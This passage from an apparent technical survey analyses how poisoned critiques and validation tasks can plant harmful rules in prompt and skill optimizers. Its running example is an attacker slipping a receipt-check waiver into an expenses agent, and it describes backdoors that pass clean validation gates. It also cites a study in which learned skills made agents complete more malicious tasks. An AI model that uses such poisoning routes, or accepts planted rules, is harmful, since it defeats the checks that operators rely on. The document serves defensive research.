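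A language model can make that decision. Suppose the threshold for the expenses agent is three votes. Both poisoned critiques recommend waiving the receipt check for Harlow Catering, so their rule should fail with two votes. But an honest critique criticizes the agent for asking Harlow Catering for a receipt that was already attached. A model could reasonably group all three under "Stop asking Harlow Catering for receipts." The rule would then pass with three votes, although the honest critique did not support waiving the check.

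The matching model can just as easily be too strict. If three honest critiques say "ask for the missing receipt," "don't approve a claim without proof of payment" and "check that documents are complete," it may count them as three rules with one vote each. Looser matching makes this split less likely, but it also makes it easier for an attacker's rule to be credited with votes from honest critiques. The matching model also reads text that the attacker has influenced, and the fake-feedback attacks of Zhao and colleagues worked because an optimizer mistook such text for real ratings.

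A fixed list of permitted edits avoids this problem. Each critic may only choose from the list, and an ordinary program counts the choices. The votes for the expenses agent might look like this:

| Permitted edit | Votes |
|---|---|
| Subtract refunds | 9 |
| Total each currency separately | 6 |
| Ask for missing receipts | 2 |
| Accept a card slip in place of a receipt | 2 |

No critique can propose waiving the check for one supplier, because that is not on the list. The attacker can at most vote for the most harmful entry, here the card slip, which fails with two votes. Because the count is exact, it is also possible to prove limits on the damage. But if the designers did not foresee that hotels in some cities charge a tourist tax on a separate bill, that lesson cannot enter the prompt, even if 20 critiques would have supported it.

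Sentences with blanks are a compromise. If the list includes "Ask for a receipt above €__" and five critiques propose 20, 25, 25, 30 and 1,000, the program can fill in the median, 25. The classical tools work as intended for numeric blanks. A blank for a supplier's name is much riskier, because it would let the attacker's rule back in.

Instead of counting, a designer might ask a model which proposed edits are worth keeping. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skill texts written for the same agent and the same kind of task, and asked which would work better. They had already measured how well the agent performed with each skill. Over 151 pairs, the model was right 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the skills' measured performance differed by at least five percentage points, it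 picked the better one only 15.8% of the time.

The model did much better, at 73.8%, when it scored each skill on three criteria: whether it explains the causes of failures, whether it gives specific actions, and whether it lists risky actions to avoid. Huang and colleagues derived these criteria from skill pairs in the same experiments, so the figure may be optimistic. The criteria also measure usefulness, not safety. A poisoned rule can easily be specific and can include a plausible explanation.

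### A geometric median of scores

Matching is no problem when critics return numbers. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models that score an answer on several attributes. Such panels usually average their judges' scores, but *ROPOLL* uses the geometric median instead. A short loop computes it by starting at the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average, in which each judge's weight is one divided by the distance between its scores and the current estimate.

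Acharya and colleagues assume Huber's contamination model, with a separate rate αᵢ for each judge i. Their experiments used 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters, but each main panel had only three judges. On three benchmarks with reference scores, they replaced 10% to 50% of the judges' scores with bad ones. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

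| Replacement scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | Error up to 6.4% larger, typically 0.9% |
| True scores plus random noise | Error slightly larger |
| All zeros | Within 0.3 points of the mean's error |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Within 0.3 points of the mean's error |
| Each attribute set at random to its lowest or highest score | Smaller error, such as 1.18 against 1.45 at 30% |
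| Values far off the scale | Much smaller error, such as 9.2 against 4,951 at 40% |

Both results in the last row are useless, despite how impressive the row looks. The scores in that example run from 0 to 4, so an error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale. The median fails when most of the judges are bad, and with a panel of only three at a 40% rate, that happens on 35% of the answers.

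Acharya and colleagues also prove that the mean has unbounded bias at any positive contamination rate, however many judges there are. In the proof, one of N judges produces a bias of size B by returning a score NB/αᵢ away from the truth, which is far off the scale when B is large. Clipping every score to the range from 0 to K before averaging would defeat this construction, because it limits the bias on each attribute to αK, where α is the average contamination rate. On a scale from 0 to 4, this limit is 1.2 points at a rate of 30% and about 0.15 points at the 3.6% rate in the expenses example.

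Real judges seldom score far outside the scale. In these experiments, scores on the benchmark with the 0-to-4 scale ranged from −1 to 4. A clipped mean would therefore have been a fairer comparison than the plain mean. The row with random lowest and highest scores is better evidence for the geometric median, because clipping would not change those scores. There, the geometric median reduced the error by about 19% with the same three judges. It also beat the coordinate-wise median, which again missed the odd combinations.

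A median protects well against scattered errors, but the result for zeros shows that it follows identical bad scores completely once they form a majority. Suppose the true score is 3, honest judges are exactly right and 30% of scores are zeros. At least two of the three judges then give a zero on 22% of the answers. On those answers the geometric median is exactly 0, because it always equals a score that two of the three judges share. The mean is at least 1 if one judge is honest. Over all answers, the root-mean-square error is 1.39 for the geometric median and 1.2 for the mean.

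A robust panel is a sensible way to protect an optimizer's scores rᵢ when some graders are unreliable, but it doesn't protect the text of the critiques.

### Why many critics count as few

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ = 0, then n_eff = n. If ρ is positive, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

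Acharya and colleagues measured how often pairs of judges were close to the truth on the same answers and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. At that level of correlation, a panel of three is equivalent to about one and a half independent judges, and a very large panel would be equivalent to only about two. Their guarantee for correlated panels holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(β²·n_eff), where n_eff is this equivalent number of independent judges and β is below one half. For n_eff = 1.5 the bound is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. They acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for panels this small.

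Other studies measured directly how correlated errors were and found similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data.

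| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges built on five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The panel scored 72.0% overall, and its best member scored 71.8%. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. People also disagree on these items, which may explain part of the correlation, but Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty accounted for only a small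 share of the gap.

Small changes to a judge do not make it independent. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles were just as correlated as judges with the same style. Adding a second copy of a judge, trained from a different random seed, raised n_eff by only 0.11. Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Six frontier models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models doubled this to 3.8. Despite this greater independence, the mixed panel's majority was right less often than the three frontier models in the table (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

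The 55 critiques of the expenses agent all come from one critic model. The formula does not apply to them directly, because the studies had several judges look at the same item, whereas each critique concerns a different task. The tasks supply separate evidence, but the critic's own errors can recur on every task. If the critic habitually recommends shorter answers, 30 critiques may recommend them, and those 30 votes are evidence of one habit. Running the same critic five times on a poisoned task is no better, since it may well produce five matching critiques that all stem from the same bad task.

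Using critics from different model families should help somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Fifty-five judges would be equivalent to 1.9 independent ones at the first correlation and 2.8 at the second.

### Trace2Skill's preference for recurring edits

Trace2Skill, which merges proposed edits in a tree, comes closest to voting among current systems. Its merge prompt includes a "prevalent pattern bias": the model should treat similar edits from several independent proposals as evidence of a systematic property of the task, prioritize them, and express them as general principles.

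The idea is sound for uncontaminated data. Ni and colleagues report that in one run with 323 proposals, between 16% and 55% of the proposals supported each of the four most common lessons. These lessons included checking formulas after writing them and deleting spreadsheet rows in a safe order. A lesson that so many separate tasks support is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

But the prompt sets no threshold, and no program counts anything. Ni and colleagues write that the merge discards idiosyncratic edits, yet the prompt they print also instructs the model to "include all unique, non-redundant edits." An edit that appears once may therefore well survive, and recurrence only raises its priority. Some lessons from the same run have about 4% support, or roughly 13 proposals. Two poisoned claims in 55 have nearly the same share.

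The tree also makes it hard to see how much support an edit has. If the poisoned rule survives the earlier merges, it may appear in two of the last three texts, which looks like majority support even though the rule came from only 2 of the 55 original critiques. An honest rule from 40 critiques could look the same at that point.

An attacker who repeats one message across several tasks gains even more, because the prompt favors repetition. BadEvolve reached 69% attack success against Trace2Skill with 20 poisoned tasks. These were a third of the task set, a larger share than some of Trace2Skill's most common honest lessons had. The instruction to generalize could make the attack worse by turning several critiques about one supplier into a rule about all regular suppliers, which is broader than anything the attacker wrote.

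A designer could fix the counting without giving up the tree. Each proposed edit would carry a list of the tasks behind it, every merge would combine the lists, and a program would count the distinct tasks at the end. A model would still decide which edits match, but anyone who checked the listed tasks could see an inflated count.

Another experiment by Ni and colleagues suggests that preferring well-supported edits need not reduce accuracy much. They took at most 15 edits, those with the most supporting tasks, and tested many subsets to find the best combination. The resulting skill beat the one built from all edits on most measures. Much of the gain probably came from the search, so this does not show that a plain threshold would do as well. A simpler search, which added one widely supported edit at a time, never matched the skill built from all edits.

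### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a critic proposes a certain rule on a share p of tasks if the rule is good, and on a share q if it is bad. If the critiques are independent, m critiques that agree multiply the odds in favor of the rule by

(p/q)^m.

With p = 20% and q = 2%, three such critiques raise the odds by a factor of 1,000. If all three come from one error that the critic repeats, the factor is only 10. If one attacker caused all three, their agreement is no evidence for the rule, because the attacker would have made them agree anyway.

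Agreement should therefore count only when more critiques agree than one attacker could control, which is why the three-user requirement exists. The critiques should also come from more than one model family, or the company should confirm the lesson without relying on the critic. For a refund, a program can redo the addition. The company also needs an exact way to match critiques, or a person to read the ones a model has grouped.

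For a vote to work, honest critiques must also have had a chance to disagree. If none of the 53 honest claims involves Harlow Catering, none of their critiques will object to waiving its receipt check. The attacker's two critiques are then the only ones that mention the supplier, and the rule passes two to nothing. Counting the other 53 as votes against would block the rule, but it would also block every honest lesson about a rare situation. It is more informative to collect further claims for the same supplier from other customers and check whether their critiques support the rule.

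## Accepting updates by score

A validation gate accepts or rejects an update based on the agent's scores on validation tasks. Robust statistics applies more directly to this step than to any other part of the loop because scores, unlike critiques, can be averaged and sorted. Designers can even calculate how much a few poisoned validation tasks can affect the decision.

### How SkillOpt and GEPA choose

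SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues' optimizer, divides its tasks into three sets. It draws critiques from the training tasks, uses the selection tasks to decide which edits to keep, and measures the final result on the test tasks. In each round, a model ranks the proposed edits by expected usefulness, and SkillOpt applies the top few. The edited skill file replaces the current one only if its average score on the selection tasks is strictly higher.

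If the score does not rise, SkillOpt undoes the edits but keeps a record of them and of the drop in score. It shows this record to the optimizer model for the rest of the epoch so that the model doesn't propose the same edits again. This saves effort on clean data, but if poisoned selection tasks cause SkillOpt to reject a good edit, the record steers the model away from that edit in later rounds.

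GEPA keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single current one. Agrawal and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Have a model rewrite the prompt based on the feedback, and run the new prompt on the same batch.
3. If the batch score rises, run the new prompt on all validation tasks and add it to the pool.
4. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

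For step 1, GEPA finds the best score any prompt has reached on each validation task. It keeps the prompts that have the best score on at least one task, and drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt has the best score.

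The batch check in step 3 is weak evidence of improvement. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, examined 458 rewritten prompts that had passed this check on batches of three tasks, in runs of GEPA and some variants. On the full validation set, only 233 did better than their predecessors, and 171 did worse. Contamination weakens the check further, because it tests each rewrite on the same tasks that prompted it. If one task in a batch of three is poisoned, a prompt with the harmful rule gets that task "right" and passes unless it does worse on the other two.

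### How far poisoned tasks can move an average

Suppose the company with the expenses agent keeps another n = 50 claims for validation. For each claim i, the paired gain is the new prompt's score minus the old prompt's score:

dᵢ = rᵢ(θ′) − rᵢ(θ)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so dᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The gate accepts the new prompt if the average gain G = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n is above zero.

Now an attacker replaces k of the claims. Each replacement can change one dᵢ by at most 2, from −1 to 1, and leaves the others as they were. The average therefore shifts by at most

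2k/n.

If two of the 50 claims are poisoned, they can shift the observed gain by at most 0.08. An observed gain above 0.08 therefore means the gain on the original 50 claims must have been positive, whatever the attacker wrote. With an observed gain of 0.06, the original claims could have shown a loss of 0.02. The bound requires only that scores have a limited range, so it holds without identifying the poisoned claims or assuming anything about the critiques.

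If the attacker can only add claims, the margin is smaller. The two poisoned claims contribute at most 2/50 = 0.04 to the average, so a gain above 0.04 guarantees that the new prompt does better on the other 48.

A safety margin also makes the gate reject useful edits. The attacker can lower the observed gain as well as raise it, so a gate with a margin of 0.08 is only certain to accept edits with a true gain above 0.16. Some edits are probably that good, since SkillOpt gained 39 points on spreadsheets with only a handful of edits. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, its total gain was under 10 points, and a margin of 0.08 would probably have blocked most of the edits. Adding validation tasks reduces the margin needed only if the attacker can't poison them at the same rate. An attacker who controls 4% of all claims can shift the average by 0.08 whether there are 50 claims or 5,000.

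### One task can keep a prompt in GEPA's pool

GEPA's pool depends on the maximum score for each task. A maximum has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single bad value can make it arbitrarily large. Similarly, a single poisoned task can keep a harmful prompt in the pool.

Suppose prompt A gets 49 honest validation claims right and prompt B gets only 40 of them right. A dominates B, so GEPA never builds on B. The attacker then adds a fiftieth claim whose reference answer waives the receipt check. Only B, which contains that rule, gives this answer, so A no longer dominates B. Counting ties, A has the best score on 49 claims and B on 41, so GEPA picks B in 41/90, or 46%, of rounds.

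B will not be the final prompt because its average is much lower than A's. The danger is that GEPA rewrites B until it also handles the other claims well, and the rewritten prompt still waives the receipt check.

Going back to a single best prompt would avoid this, but the pool is a large part of why GEPA works. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues found an average gain of 12.4 points with the pool and 6.1 points when they always rewrote the best prompt. On clean data, it makes sense to keep a prompt with a lower average if it does better on some problems. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on competition mathematics in which GEPA kept a prompt averaging 0.912 alongside one averaging 0.919 for this reason.

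A compromise would be to drop a prompt if another one has a higher average and does at least as well on all but k tasks. Then k poisoned tasks alone could not keep B in the pool. But the rule would also drop a prompt whose only strength was a rare kind of claim, a drawback it shares with a vote threshold.

### Medians of block averages

*Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2016) shows how to compare candidates without letting a few extreme values decide the result. The method builds on the median of means, an estimator that divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. In the tournament, every two candidates play a match. The candidate with the smaller average error on a block wins that block, and the candidate that wins more than half the blocks wins the match. If two candidates make nearly identical predictions,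 the match is a draw. A candidate that never loses a match advances to the final round.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove their results for uncorrupted data with occasional extreme values. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) extends the approach to data with arbitrary outliers. *Robust classification via MOM minimization* (2018) states that the median is reliable as long as there are fewer outliers than half the number of blocks, since most blocks are then clean. It recommends using about twice as many blocks as outliers.

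If two of 50 claims are poisoned, splitting the claims into five blocks of ten satisfies the condition. The poisoned claims can affect at most two blocks, so a prompt that loses all three clean blocks cannot win the match. But a bad prompt that wins both poisoned blocks needs only one clean block to win the match. Suppose an edit has no real effect and wins a clean block 40% of the time by luck. Without poisoning, it wins the match 32% of the time, because it needs at least three of the five blocks. If the attacker guarantees it two blocks, it wins 78% of the time.

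For scores between 0 and 1, median-of-means is hardly better than a plain average at this size. Giummarra and colleagues found that paired gains had a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.32, depending on the task and optimizer. At 0.3, the average of a block of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the attacker lifts two blocks above the rest, the median becomes the highest of the three clean averages, which is about 0.08 too high on average, the same as the plain average's worst case. The median is much more useful when scores have no upper limit. If the company measured each answer's error in euros, one claim for a million euros could determine the plain average, but with median-of-means it could distort only one block's average.

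### Proposing a list and letting trusted tasks choose

All of this assumes that most validation tasks are honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what can be learned when only a share α of the data, which may be less than half, comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. If α is one half or less, the bad data can pass for the honest data.

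Two ways around this have been proposed. In list-decodable learning, the method returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. In the semi-verified model, the learner also has a small set of verified data, known to come from the right distribution, and can use it to choose from the list. The number of verified data points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

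For numerical data, the list comes from an algorithm that looks for data points with unusually strong influence on the result. Text has no such measure of influence, but an optimizer can make a list in a cruder way. It draws small random groups of tasks, learns a separate prompt from each group, and uses trusted tasks to pick the best prompt. In the expenses example, the 11 groups of five claims would give 11 prompts, at least nine of them from clean groups. The method works even at extreme contamination rates. If half of all claims were poisoned, a random group of five would have a 1/32 chance of being clean, and 100 such groups would include at least one clean group 96% of the time.

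This only requires one group to yield a good prompt from clean critiques, so there is no need to average critiques, measure the distance between them or decide whether two of them agree. However, a lesson that becomes clear only from many claims will not appear on the list, and choosing one prompt discards the lessons from the other groups. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out a similar weakness in the numerical version, where an inaccurate list leads to an inaccurate final answer because the trusted data can only be used to choose from what is on it.

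The logarithm also makes the method sound cheaper than it is. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, measuring the accuracy of m prompts to within γ, all at once and with 95% confidence, takes about

ln(40m) / (2γ²)

trusted tasks. For 11 prompts and γ = 0.1, that is 305. A list ten times as long needs only 420, but the company has to find and check the first 305, far more than the 55 claims it learns from. Comparing prompts on the same tasks usually takes fewer, because the difficulty of each task cancels out. The trusted tasks must also be a fair sample of the agent's real work. A set of easy claims that staff happened to have checked would not qualify.

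### Gates that allow for chance

Even without an attacker, a small rise in a validation score may be luck, and an average can conceal tasks that an edit has broken. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a gate for both problems. It runs the old and new skill files on the same tasks and counts the wins w (tasks that only the new file solves) and the losses ℓ (tasks that only the old file solves). Wins must exceed λℓ, where λ ≥ 1 makes a loss count for more than a win, and the share of previously solved tasks that the edit breaks must stay below a limit. The wins must also be unlikely to be chance. The gate computes

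p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w],

where Bin is the number of successes in w + ℓ independent trials, each with a success probability of λ/(1 + λ). It accepts the edit only if p is below a chosen level. For λ = 1 this is the chance of getting at least w heads in w + ℓ coin tosses. Five wins and three losses give p = 0.36, and eight wins with no losses give 0.004.

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with SkillOpt's edits on five benchmarks and four models. With SkillOpt's own gate, accepted edits made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it could previously solve. SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of the 20 settings and matched it in the other. Its final scores were higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing wins and losses without the statistical test gave 6.2 of those points.

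SAGE assumes honest tasks, but poisoned ones could mislead its test. With λ = 1 and a significance level of 5%, an edit passes with five wins and no losses (p = 0.03). If an attacker had replaced two of the tasks, the true result could have been three wins and two losses. A cautious gate would therefore count two wins as losses before running the test. To guard against both chance and poisoning in this way, it would require 11 wins and no losses, which is a gain of 0.22 on a set of 50 tasks.

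VALVE applies a gate to a much longer run of learning. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, gave a coding agent a stream of about 1,000 tasks in each of four software repositories. The agent attempted each task three times. When some attempts succeeded and others failed, a model compared them and proposed new skills and principles. VALVE added a proposal to the agent's memory only if it raised the success rate on a fixed set of 50 validation tasks by at least two percentage points. These are averages over three models and four repositories, measured on 100 separate tasks:

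| | Final success rate | Fall from the best point of the run |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 63.9% | |
| Learning without the gate | 64.9% | 6.1 points |
| SkillOpt | 71.1% | 3.6 points |
| VALVE | 78.9% | 1.5 points |

Without the gate, the agent lost nearly everything it had gained and collected 11 times as many items in memory. The gate more than doubled the average run time, from 51 hours to 122. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) also found that testing skills in practice was worthwhile. Its system checks the format of new skills, has a model review them and tries them on held-out tasks. Removing the trials lowered success by 10 points, more than removing any other check.

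"Certified" in the title of the VALVE paper refers to two statements about future tasks from the same repository. With 95% confidence, the true gain from learning is at most 4.8 points smaller than the gain measured on the 100 evaluation tasks. With the same confidence, the true drop from the best version of the memory to the final one is at most 6.5 points larger than the measured drop, if the memory went through no more than eight versions. Both figures assume that the paired gains have a variance of at most 0.025. Li and colleagues also derive a limit on the average harm from any accepted update, and this limit depends on the size of the validation set.

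These guarantees require the validation tasks, the evaluation tasks and the stream to be separate random samples from one distribution. Poisoned tasks violate this assumption, so the guarantees do not cover them. Certifying robustness to poisoning takes a different kind of proof. If someone replaced two of the 100 evaluation tasks, the measured gain could be off by another 4 points. The gate is more exposed, because replacing one task in a validation set of 50 can shift the average gain by 4 points, which is twice the threshold. A single poisoned task could therefore get a harmful update accepted.

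### Using the same validation tasks again

VALVE and SkillOpt check every proposal against the same validation tasks. Each check gives a useless edit another chance to look good. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the effect for K proposals that make no real difference. If paired gains have a standard deviation of σ, the best of the K proposals will appear to gain about

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln K).

For σ = 0.24, n = 50 and K = 20, the figures from one of their SkillOpt runs, that is 8.3 points. The formula treats the proposals as independent, which they are not, so it is only a rough guide. They compared it with actual results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

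| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain expected from chance | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 7.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 15.6 | not calculated | −3.2 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

In the first run, the only accepted edit told the agent to include qualifying phrases, which made its answers longer, and the scoring penalized the added length on the test questions. The second run is harder to explain by luck alone. The agent scored 0.62 on the validation questions before learning but 0.82 on the test questions, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. In the last run, the gain was clearly larger than chance would produce, and most of it carried over to the test.

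An attacker can also benefit from this kind of luck. A harmful rule that does not affect ordinary tasks does not improve the agent's true performance on them, but the agent's score may still rise because its answers vary from run to run. If that happens 40% of the time, the rule has a 92% chance of passing a gate without a margin at least once in five independent attempts. A harmful rule can also pass alongside a useful edit, because SkillOpt and VALVE test each update as a whole.

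Wang and colleagues state that SAGE's test controls the error of a single comparison and does not correct for reuse. Li and colleagues account for reuse in their limit on the harm from accepted updates, but the limit loosens as the number of possible sequences of accepted updates grows. Lugosi and Mendelson avoid most of the problem by using a new third of the data for each stage of the tournament. Splitting 50 validation claims this way would leave about 17 per stage, so a company with few tasks may do better to require a larger gain and keep another set for a single final test.

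### Harm that the validation tasks do not test

A gate that measures clean accuracy without error can still accept a backdoor, because a backdoor can leave that accuracy intact. Koh and colleagues used 100 clean validation questions in the question-answering runs where the attacker's rule survived every time. None of the questions contained the trigger, so a margin, a median or a significance test would not have helped. Using trusted tasks to choose from a list can miss a backdoor for the same reason.

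A score can also reward the harm itself. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become more harmful as they learn skills from their own work. Each of its 25 episodes contained nine malicious tasks, nine related ordinary tasks and three final ordinary tasks in a new session. The study combined four agents, all running on MiniMax-M2.7, with various skill-learning methods. In 17 of 21 combinations, the agents completed more of the malicious tasks than they did without learning. In 15 combinations they also completed more of the ordinary tasks, so a company that measured only usefulness would have seen an improvement.

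SkillOpt's gate did not prevent this. These are the shares of malicious tasks that the agents completed:

| Agent | No learning | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 56.4% |
| Hermes | 43.6% | 66.2% |
| OpenClaw | 44.0% | 52.0% |

SkillOpt keeps edits that raise the success rate, even when success means carrying out a harmful request. Each figure covers 225 tasks, so the rise for Hermes is far too large to be chance, but the rise for Claude Code could easily be chance. Mao and colleagues did not run SkillOpt without its gate, so the table doesn't isolate the gate's effect. SkillOpt had one of the better safety records in the study. None of its agents caused harm in the new session, although on OpenClaw this was because the agent never loaded the unsafe skills.

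Mao and colleagues also compared usefulness and safety as criteria for keeping skills. On OpenClaw, with two other learning methods, agents caused harm in 21.3% of the new-session tasks. Controls that considered only usefulness reduced this to 8.0% and raised the completion of ordinary tasks from 53.3% to 72.0%. Adding a model that rated each skill's risk reduced harm to 4.0%, but completion fell to 40.7%. Another version removed unsafe steps from a skill but restored the skill if the removal made it less useful. It had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion, which seems a better compromise for most purposes.

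For the expenses agent, the company can add safety tests to the gate and reject any update that fails them, however much it improves accuracy. If the company has 300 suppliers, it can write one claim without a receipt for each and reject any prompt that approves any of these claims. The waiver for Harlow Catering would fail this test, although it might pass every ordinary validation task. A waiver that depended on a phrase in the notes field would still get through unless a test included that phrase.

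## Contamination that carries over from round to round

A harmful rule that gets past the validation gate stays in the learned text, and the next round starts with it. Most guarantees in robust statistics cover a single aggregation step, limiting how far a few bad data points can move one result. A run has many steps, so a guarantee for the whole run also depends on how an error affects later steps. In well-behaved numerical training, clean data gradually corrects such errors, but this cannot be relied on to happen with learned text.

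### How numerical training recovers

Let eₜ be the distance between the current parameters and the best ones after round t. In the favorable case,

eₜ₊₁ ≤ c·eₜ + b,

where b is the most that bad data and sampling noise can add in one round, and c is the contraction, the share of the old error that remains after a round. If c is below 1, the error can never settle above b/(1 − c), however long the run.

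*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of this form for training with medians and trimmed means. It requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with curvature everywhere between some λ > 0 and L. Honest gradient steps then always point back toward the bottom, and the contraction factor c is L/(L + λ). If L is four times λ, c = 0.8.

Suppose training starts at the optimum and an attacker adds b = 0.1 in every round. The error can then reach these values:

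| Rounds | c = 0.8 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.85 |
| 55 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 188 |

All three columns have the same limit on a single step, but only the first has a limit for the whole run. With c = 0.8, a single bad step also fades, and less than 9% of it is left after 11 clean rounds.

This protection works in practice. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which had systematically false labels. The false labels reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain mean, but only to 87.2% with the median.

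### Small biases that add up

Even with numerical gradients, robust aggregation in each round may not be enough. Honest gradients vary because each worker computes its gradient from a small random batch. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) how an attacker can use this variation. A bad worker shifts its gradient by less than the normal variation, so nobody can detect the shift within one round, but if it shifts in the same direction every round, the shifts add up.

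They proved that any method that does not track workers across rounds can end up with a remaining error of at least the order of

δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of bad workers, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the curvature of the loss. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all belong to this class. The flatter the bowl, the weaker the pull back to the bottom and the larger the remaining error.

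Karimireddy and colleagues proposed momentum as a remedy. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁, where β sets how much of the past it keeps. Averaging cancels most of the honest noise but preserves a constant bias. For example, if honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.5 is hard to see in a single round. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the same shift is five standard deviations and easy to detect. They proved that momentum, combined with a suitable robust aggregation rule, lets training keep approaching a point where the true gradient is zero.

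The proof assumes that the same workers are bad throughout. If a different group can be bad in each round, no method converges, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. They treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

### What pulls a text back

Prompt optimization shows little sign of a general contraction. Ding and colleagues found that TextGrad did not converge steadily with either small or large batches. In one run with batches of five, the prompt from iteration 56 scored over 20% higher on validation tasks than the one from iteration 24.

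The closest equivalent is a clean task on which the harmful rule makes the agent fail. The critic may then blame the rule, and the rewriting model may delete it. Suppose the rule causes a failure on a share s of honest tasks, and each failure leads to its deletion with probability d. If these events are independent, the rule survives m honest tasks with probability

(1 − s·d)^m.

With s = 2% and d = ½, the contamination has a 58% chance of surviving 55 claims and a 6% chance of surviving 275. If s = 0, it survives forever. A backdoor is designed to have s = 0, and the waiver for Harlow Catering also has s = 0 unless an honest claim from that supplier arrives without a receipt. Liao and colleagues found that planted instructions could survive later optimization by honest participants. Even without an attacker, a prompt can keep text that new tasks do not need, as when GEPA kept task-specific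 sections.

Two optimizers imitate momentum, but neither exposes a hidden bias. *DLPO* (2025) gives the optimizer the critiques from the last three updates along with the current one. Its formula multiplies older critiques by a decay factor such as 0.9, but in practice the factor has no defined value. A poisoned critique therefore has four chances to enter the prompt, possibly at full strength each time. Ding and colleagues' optimizer returns to earlier prompts that scored well on validation tasks, and a prompt with a backdoor can score well. Unintentional noise doesn't cancel in either optimizer as it does with gradients.

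A more useful record would list the changes that each customer's claims have prompted. Suppose one customer submits a poisoned claim in each of six rounds, and the optimizer rejects the waiver each time for lack of support. The record would show six requests for the same waiver from one source. This record would not help against two claims that succeed at the first attempt, and an attacker could avoid detection by using a new account each time. An honest customer with a recurring problem would also produce a similar record, so a person would have to read the claims.

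### How clean tasks become contaminated

The recursion above treats b as fixed. In an optimizer that learns from critiques, b can grow because the critic reads the learned text and the agent's output, and a harmful rule may have changed both.

Suppose the waiver for Harlow Catering is already in the prompt. An honest claim from this supplier arrives with its receipt, and the agent correctly approves it. The critic sees the waiver and the success together and recommends extending the waiver to other regular suppliers. This critique is contaminated, even though the customer and the claim are honest and the reference answer is correct.

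If a share a of clean tasks produces such critiques, the effective contamination rate is

ε + (1 − ε)·a.

For ε = 2/55 and a = 10%, that is 13.3%, even though the attacker has added nothing new. The extra critiques also come from honest customers, so a broader version of the waiver could later meet the three-user requirement if the original had got into the prompt some other way.

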